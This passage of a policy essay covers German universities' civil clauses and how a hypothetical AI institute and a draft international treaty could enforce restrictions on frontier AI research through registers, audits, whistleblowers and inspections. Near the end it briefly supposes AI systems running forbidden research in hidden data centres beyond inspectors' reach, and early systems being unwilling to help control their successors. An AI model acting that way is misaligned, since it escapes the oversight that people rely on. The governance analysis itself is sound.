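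RWTH Aachen, a leading engineering university, did have one. By the same account, it received at least $1,220,190, including its two largest grants, of about $210,000 each, between April 2018 and early 2019. The university responded that the research had dual use, and its rector asked the public to trust the scientists' sense of responsibility.

That defence is nearly always available. Some of these grants may have complied with a clause that restricts only the purpose of research. A rule based on who the partner is, like IIIM's, would at least have flagged the Pentagon.

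Another RWTH project is harder to excuse. Gomez and Frisch, citing Stern and the investigative group Correctiv, write that the university worked with the arms maker Rheinmetall and its Turkish partner BMC on a 2016 feasibility study for a tank factory in Turkey. Westfalen-Blatt's *Keine militärische Forschung* (2019) also reports that RWTH worked briefly for BMC despite the university's clause.

In Bremen, the dispute was over the word "peaceful". A public university and the army's personnel office planned a computing degree course for women. A lawyer who examined the clause concluded that "peaceful" meant "non-military", which ruled out any cooperation with the army. The state government replied that the constitution gives the army the task of keeping the peace. Ostrand should expect a frontier developer to interpret "safe" just as broadly.

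Nobody appears to have lost a job, a grant or a title over any of these cases. By the universities' own accounts, the clauses have still had some effect. RWTH told Science|Business that it had stopped a project to improve a foreign company's vehicle production line when the vehicles became military ones. The Technical University of Berlin says it makes its academics prove, in cases of doubt, that their research doesn't primarily serve military purposes. But Boehnke thinks the clauses exist only "on paper" unless outsiders expose researchers who take defence money.

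An insider could do little to enforce the University of Kassel's clause. It said that research and teaching "are to" serve non-military purposes, which left room for exceptions. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl add that a provision for disclosing outside funding had not come into effect and that no committee existed to examine cases. A professor who suspected a breach would therefore have had no list of grants to check and no one responsible for hearing her complaint.

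### Academic freedom

The German constitution protects freedom of research, and a professor can invoke it against her own university. The law professor Michael Sachs advised the University of Cologne's senate on a proposed civil clause. His paper *Grenzen der Forschungsfreiheit und Aufnahme einer Zivilklausel in die Grundordnung* (2013) argues that even a cautiously worded clause would infringe that freedom. A conflicting constitutional principle could justify the infringement, but Sachs finds no principle in the constitution against everything connected with the military. He concludes that, at the very least, parliament would have to pass a law. The senate rejected the proposal, but Cologne adopted a clause in 2015 after the state encouraged universities to do so.

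Supporters of the clauses rely on the constitution's commitment to peace, which takes precedence over a researcher's freedom according to two legal opinions. Another law professor, Friedhelm Hufen, answers that the relevant article covers only wars of aggression and other acts of war that break international law. Hufen's argument is the stronger one where a clause bans all military work, because the same constitution provides for an army. The courts have not settled the question.

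An AI rule at a German public university would face the same objection and be harder to defend, since the constitution contains no article on AI. The university could appeal to the state's duty to protect life, but it would have to convince a judge that a particular project endangers life. A rule about the university's own resources is probably safer, because the university can refuse to lend its cluster, sign a contract or put its name on a report without telling any professor what to study. Ostrand, as a private employer, can direct its staff's work much more freely.

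The University of Passau avoided the problem in 2016 by creating an ethics commission that advises researchers who ask for help. Hufen accepts voluntary advice, but thinks that sanctions, pressure and compulsory consultation each need a specific justification. A voluntary committee is therefore the least open to legal challenge, but a researcher with something to hide is unlikely to consult it.

### The states step in

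Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the clauses a matter of national defence. That year, the presidents of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, called for a critical rethink, according to the working paper *informelles Arbeitsdokument Militarisierung der Forschung*. In 2025, Rheinmetall's technology chief told The Japan Times that the clauses were "a relic of the past".

Bavaria went furthest, prohibiting its universities in July 2024 from adopting civil clauses, which restrict research to civil uses. Bayerischer Landtag's *Protokollauszug 26. Plenum* (2024) records a supporter of the law calling such clauses unconstitutional and citing the German association of university professors. A trade union and many others challenged the law, and the state's constitutional court ruled in March 2026.

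The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof dismissed the challenge to the ban as inadmissible, according to its *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), although some summaries of the ruling describe this as approval. The complainants had not shown that the ban violated a basic right, because it favours individual freedom by stopping universities from preventing inventors from using their own results. Only a university or faculty could complain about lost self-government, and none had joined the case. The court struck down a different provision, which forced universities to work with the army whenever the ministry found this necessary for national security, because only the federal parliament can legislate on defence. For now, Bavarian universities can't adopt a clause, and Bavaria can't order them to work with the army. A bill in Lower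 Saxony's parliament, the Landtag Niedersachsen, contains the Bavarian ban word for word.

Other states have loosened the clauses without forbidding them. North Rhine-Westphalia committed its universities to peaceful goals in 2014 and dropped the commitment in 2019. Since July 2026, Landtag NRW's *Gesetz betreffend die Stärkung der Hochschullandschaft (Hochschulstärkungsgesetz)* (2026) has let them adopt the goal of a society that is peaceful, democratic, sustainable and "secure" at home and abroad. A university can easily fit weapons research under the goal of a secure society. In 2019 the University of Paderborn's president said she would not have struck the commitment from the law. In 2026 the university's senate was due to vote on replacing its own strict clause with a sentence about contributing to a peaceful and democratic society.

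dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026) reports that the university's senate removed the explicit reference to civil purposes from its clause on 4 November 2026, which makes cooperation with arms companies possible. Two of these companies employ about 4,700 people in the city, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Universität Kassel streicht sogenannte Zivilklausel und kann künftig mit Rüstungsindustrie kooperieren* (2026). In a student ballot, 82.3 percent of voters had supported keeping the old clause and adding a binding ethics commission, but turnout was 18.7 percent, so they made up only about 15 percent of all students. The new text promises researchers an orderly procedure for hard cases, so Kassel may end up with a weaker rule and a better way of applying it.

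Three other universities in the same state, however, told the news agency dpa in the summer that they had no plans to drop their clauses, according to WNOZ's *Uni Kassel ringt um Zivilklausel*. Japan's government used a different kind of pressure in 2020, when the prime minister refused to appoint six scholars whom the Science Council had nominated as members.

A government that wants its country to lead in AI could treat a non-contribution rule as Bavaria treated the civil clauses. Ostrand can't make itself immune to legislation, but it can prepare by writing the rule into private contracts with its donors and staff as well as into its statutes, because many separate contracts would be harder for a state to cancel than one paragraph of the statutes.

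### The price of a breach

Breaking such a rule hurts nobody nearby. When a laboratory pollutes a river, the people downstream complain, but nobody in Aachen suffered from the Pentagon's grants. An AI institute's contribution is even harder to notice, because any damage would follow thousands of other contributions. The rector who ought to punish the breach also gains from it, since cancelling a grant means finding the salaries somewhere else.

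A penalty deters only if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain. Suppose Ostrand's director could secretly accept 1.2 million euros (RWTH received roughly 1.2 million dollars) from a listed developer, with a 5 percent chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed 24 million euros (1.2 million divided by 0.05), which is two years of Ostrand's budget. The director knows that no board would impose that.

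| Chance that someone discovers the breach | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 1.2 million euros |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 24 million |
| 20% | more than 6 million |
| 50% | more than 2.4 million |
| 80% | more than 1.5 million |

This overstates the incentive to break the rule, because most of a grant is spent on the research it funds. If Ostrand keeps only a fifth of the money for general expenses, it gains 240,000 euros, and a penalty above 4.8 million euros would deter it even if the chance of discovery were 5 percent. A penalty that large would still close several research groups, so raising the chance of discovery is more promising than raising the penalty.

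Ostrand also needs penalties that its board would use. Penalties for a researcher could range from losing access to the cluster for six months to dismissal, which is the punishment Conjecture set for deliberate leaks. Punishing the institute itself is harder because someone would have to receive the fine. Ostrand could deposit 1.2 million euros with an independent foundation, which would give the money to a hospital charity if an outside arbiter found a serious breach. If the real gain from a breach were 240,000 euros, the deposit would deter a selfish director as long as the chance of discovery was above 20 percent.

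### Raising the chance of discovery

A public register of partners and grants would be the most cost-effective measure. Bremen's higher education act provides for one, and the university's database lists each outside-funded project's title, content, aims, duration, funder and amount of funding. A reader would have learned nothing from the locust study's title, but would have had reason to ask about the project after seeing the funder's name. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl repeat four questions for separating military from civil research: who pays, who chooses the topic, who controls the results and who decides on publication. Ostrand could include a column for each question in its register.

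The register would have to add columns for computing loans, data agreements and free access to models. It will still miss favours that nobody declares. Some companies will refuse to be listed, and the institute should decline to work with them, because an exception for confidential partners would cover exactly the partners the public ought to know about.

Outside auditors can look for what the register leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests doing the same at AI companies. Ostrand is too small for a resident inspector, but an auditor could examine ten of the 50 or so projects it starts each year. A project that broke the rule would have about a 20 percent chance of being examined, and a lower chance of being caught, because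 the auditor would also have to recognise the breach. An auditor whom the director can hire and dismiss has the same conflict of interest as the rector, so the donors or the outside members of the board should appoint the auditor for a fixed term.

Colleagues usually know about a breach before any auditor does. The law often protects employees who report crimes or breaches of certain regulations, but breaking Ostrand's rule will seldom be illegal because the rule is a private promise. The employment contract therefore has to protect people who report breaches. A doctoral student who reports her supervisor needs a new supervisor and guaranteed funding until she finishes; without them, it would be unwise for her to report anything. Reports should go to someone outside the institute who can keep her name secret.

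Scher also recommends rewards for reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Ostrand collects no fines, so it would have to offer a fixed sum, perhaps 20,000 euros. A reward may attract malicious reports, but a false report is fairly easy to check in an institute of 60 researchers.

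Signed statements are even cheaper. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different parts of an organisation regularly certify that no forbidden research is under way or planned. If each of the five has a 10 percent chance of refusing to sign a false statement, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 41 percent. Scher concedes this wouldn't stop a highly competent adversary. But signing would make the dual-use defence awkward for a professor, because she could no longer claim she hadn't thought about whether her research was forbidden.

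Suppose these measures give Ostrand independent chances of discovery of 30 percent from the register, 20 percent from the auditor and 25 percent from colleagues, plus the original 5 percent. The chance that all four miss a breach is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95, or about 40 percent. Discovery is then about 60 percent likely, and the penalty needed to offset a gain of 1.2 million falls from 24 million to about 2 million. The real improvement would be smaller, because a director who hides a grant from the register will also try to hide it from the auditor.

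### Funders and other institutions

A funder is a better enforcer than a rector because it gains nothing from a forbidden grant. Ostrand's main donor could require the institute to repay two years of support after a serious breach, and let an arbiter whom both sides accept decide whether one has occurred. The agreement should also penalize concealment, so that an institute loses less by reporting its own mistake than by hiding it.

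Public funding can enforce a non-contribution rule only while the funder wants the rule. A funder that opposes it can just as easily penalize an institution for having one. Paderborn's student union warned that keeping the strict clause could exclude the university from future government projects with both civil and military uses.

An institution that refuses a grant on its own may also achieve little, because a competitor takes it. Carlo Masala, a professor at the German army's university in Munich, joked to Times Higher Education that he liked the civil clause because it eliminated his competitors. If ten institutes could do the same work for a developer and nine refuse, the tenth gets the money and the developer still gets its result. An agreement among all ten to refuse would solve this problem, but it would also increase the reward for breaking the agreement.

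Scientists have made such agreements before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. But the biologists feared organisms escaping from their own laboratories, while an AI institute that breaks an agreement will probably notice no harm.

Institutes that compete for the same grants could therefore audit one another. Each has a reason to catch a rival that secretly takes developers' money. Two institutes that audit each other may agree to overlook violations, so a ring is better, in which Ostrand audits a second institute, the second audits a third, and the third audits Ostrand. Before they sign anything, their lawyers should check that a joint refusal to deal with named companies doesn't break competition law.

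### When researchers leave

None of these measures applies to people who no longer work at the institute. Ostrand's rule allows its graduates to join a developer, and three do each year. An employee who has worked on a secret project can also resign and start at a frontier developer as soon as her notice ends.

The law gives Ostrand few ways to stop her. California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. German courts enforce them for up to two years, but only if the former employer pays at least half the person's previous earnings throughout the ban. If three researchers who each earned 80,000 euros left every year, Ostrand would eventually be paying six people 40,000 euros each, a total of 240,000 euros a year, or 2 percent of its budget. It could afford this for the few people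 who know a dangerous unpublished result, but hardly for everyone. It also isn't clear that a court would treat a non-profit institute as a developer's competitor.

A confidentiality agreement is more widely enforceable, but covers less. It can protect the code and measurements from the study of redundant calculations, but a researcher who worked on the study will remember the result. She can keep her promise never to mention the study and still suggest that her new team look for the same redundancy. Ostrand would struggle to prove where the suggestion came from.

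An institution can still control how much departing employees take with them and what help it gives them afterward. It can end their access to files when they give notice, and go through a written list with them of what remains secret. If they found a company, it can refuse to license its code or lend processors to the company. A whole team leaving together deserves the most attention, because its members already know how to divide the work, so the developer they join gets something close to the project itself.

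An institution can also pay people to stay. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty with the computing limits described earlier, cite Project Overcast, the secret programme through which the United States employed German rocket engineers after the Second World War. States can afford this more easily than an institute that competes with developers for the same 60 people.

### What a treaty would forbid

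The treaty would turn something like Ostrand's rule into law. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes violations harder to detect or that materially advances towards artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The restrictions would cover much better training methods for general systems, methods for training across many unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips. An international body would sort the restricted work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

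Countries that joined could not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research. The draft lists funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it, which covers most of the ways a research institution contributes indirectly. Ostrand's error detector would probably remain legal, because the draft targets methods that dramatically reduce computing needs and the detector saves only 5 percent. The start-up's comparison of training methods would be more likely to be prohibited, which would also put Ostrand at risk for lending the start-up processors.

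Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because more efficient methods would weaken the treaty's computing limits, and Skerry's too. They use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 advanced chips today would take less than one after three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

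Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut computing needs by a factor of 7.2, while Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 352-fold gain for 2023 budgets. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, a single new idea could make the treaty's limits obsolete with little warning. Their last reason is that a different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start.

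### Checking people instead of machines

Chip monitoring won't reveal most of this research. Scher cites a finding that around half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 processors to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. Ostrand's cluster could run 32 such projects at once.

He therefore lists 28 possible measures, many of which concern people. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants. Governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and intelligence agencies could watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals. He also considers search warrants, sting operations and polygraphs, despite the lack of scientific evidence that polygraphs are reliable. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work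 would be most effective against secret projects, while automated code reviews would be best for organisations that have declared themselves.

The number of researchers involved is manageable. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate. If inspectors interviewed 20,000 of them once a year and spent 12 hours on each, including preparation, the work would take 240,000 hours, or about 150 full-time staff, but nobody knows how many liars they would catch.

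Secrecy would also hinder violators. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden team would eventually want a large cluster, where inspectors could check whether a training run uses any method that wasn't already known. Scher also expects most people to obey a criminal law. His guess, which he calls speculative, is that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level.

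The treaty has one clear advantage over the civil clauses, which is that the United States and China would each be eager to find a breach by the other. A German rector had no wish to find one at his own university. Scher and colleagues make the two countries the first members of the governing council and let each verify compliance independently.

### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the disadvantages. The world would forgo useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments could misuse the monitoring. Scher adds that badly designed measures could serve political repression or suppress legitimate research.

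The last danger, and the most serious for universities, is that a government that may interview researchers, read their plans and review their papers before publication can use the same powers against a critic. The precedents give some cause for concern. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default since 1946, even when private citizens produce it, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A case against a magazine might have settled the question, but the government dropped it in 1979. Export rules also held back private use of encryption until 1996, although encryption now protects ordinary payments.

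Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because between one and ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. That is a strong answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is decades away or will never come would have to accept real surveillance powers now to guard against a danger they don't believe in.

Some critics would prefer a short pause in which AI systems do the research needed to control their successors. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, since early systems might be unable to solve the problem or unwilling to help. They also admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and propose starting with measures that build trust and transparency between countries.

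Delaying research restrictions would make compliance much harder to check. Interviews and whistleblowers are useful because people still do much of the work, and they have consciences, colleagues, and careers they could lose. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. A hidden data centre could then run a forbidden project with hardly anyone for an inspector to interview.
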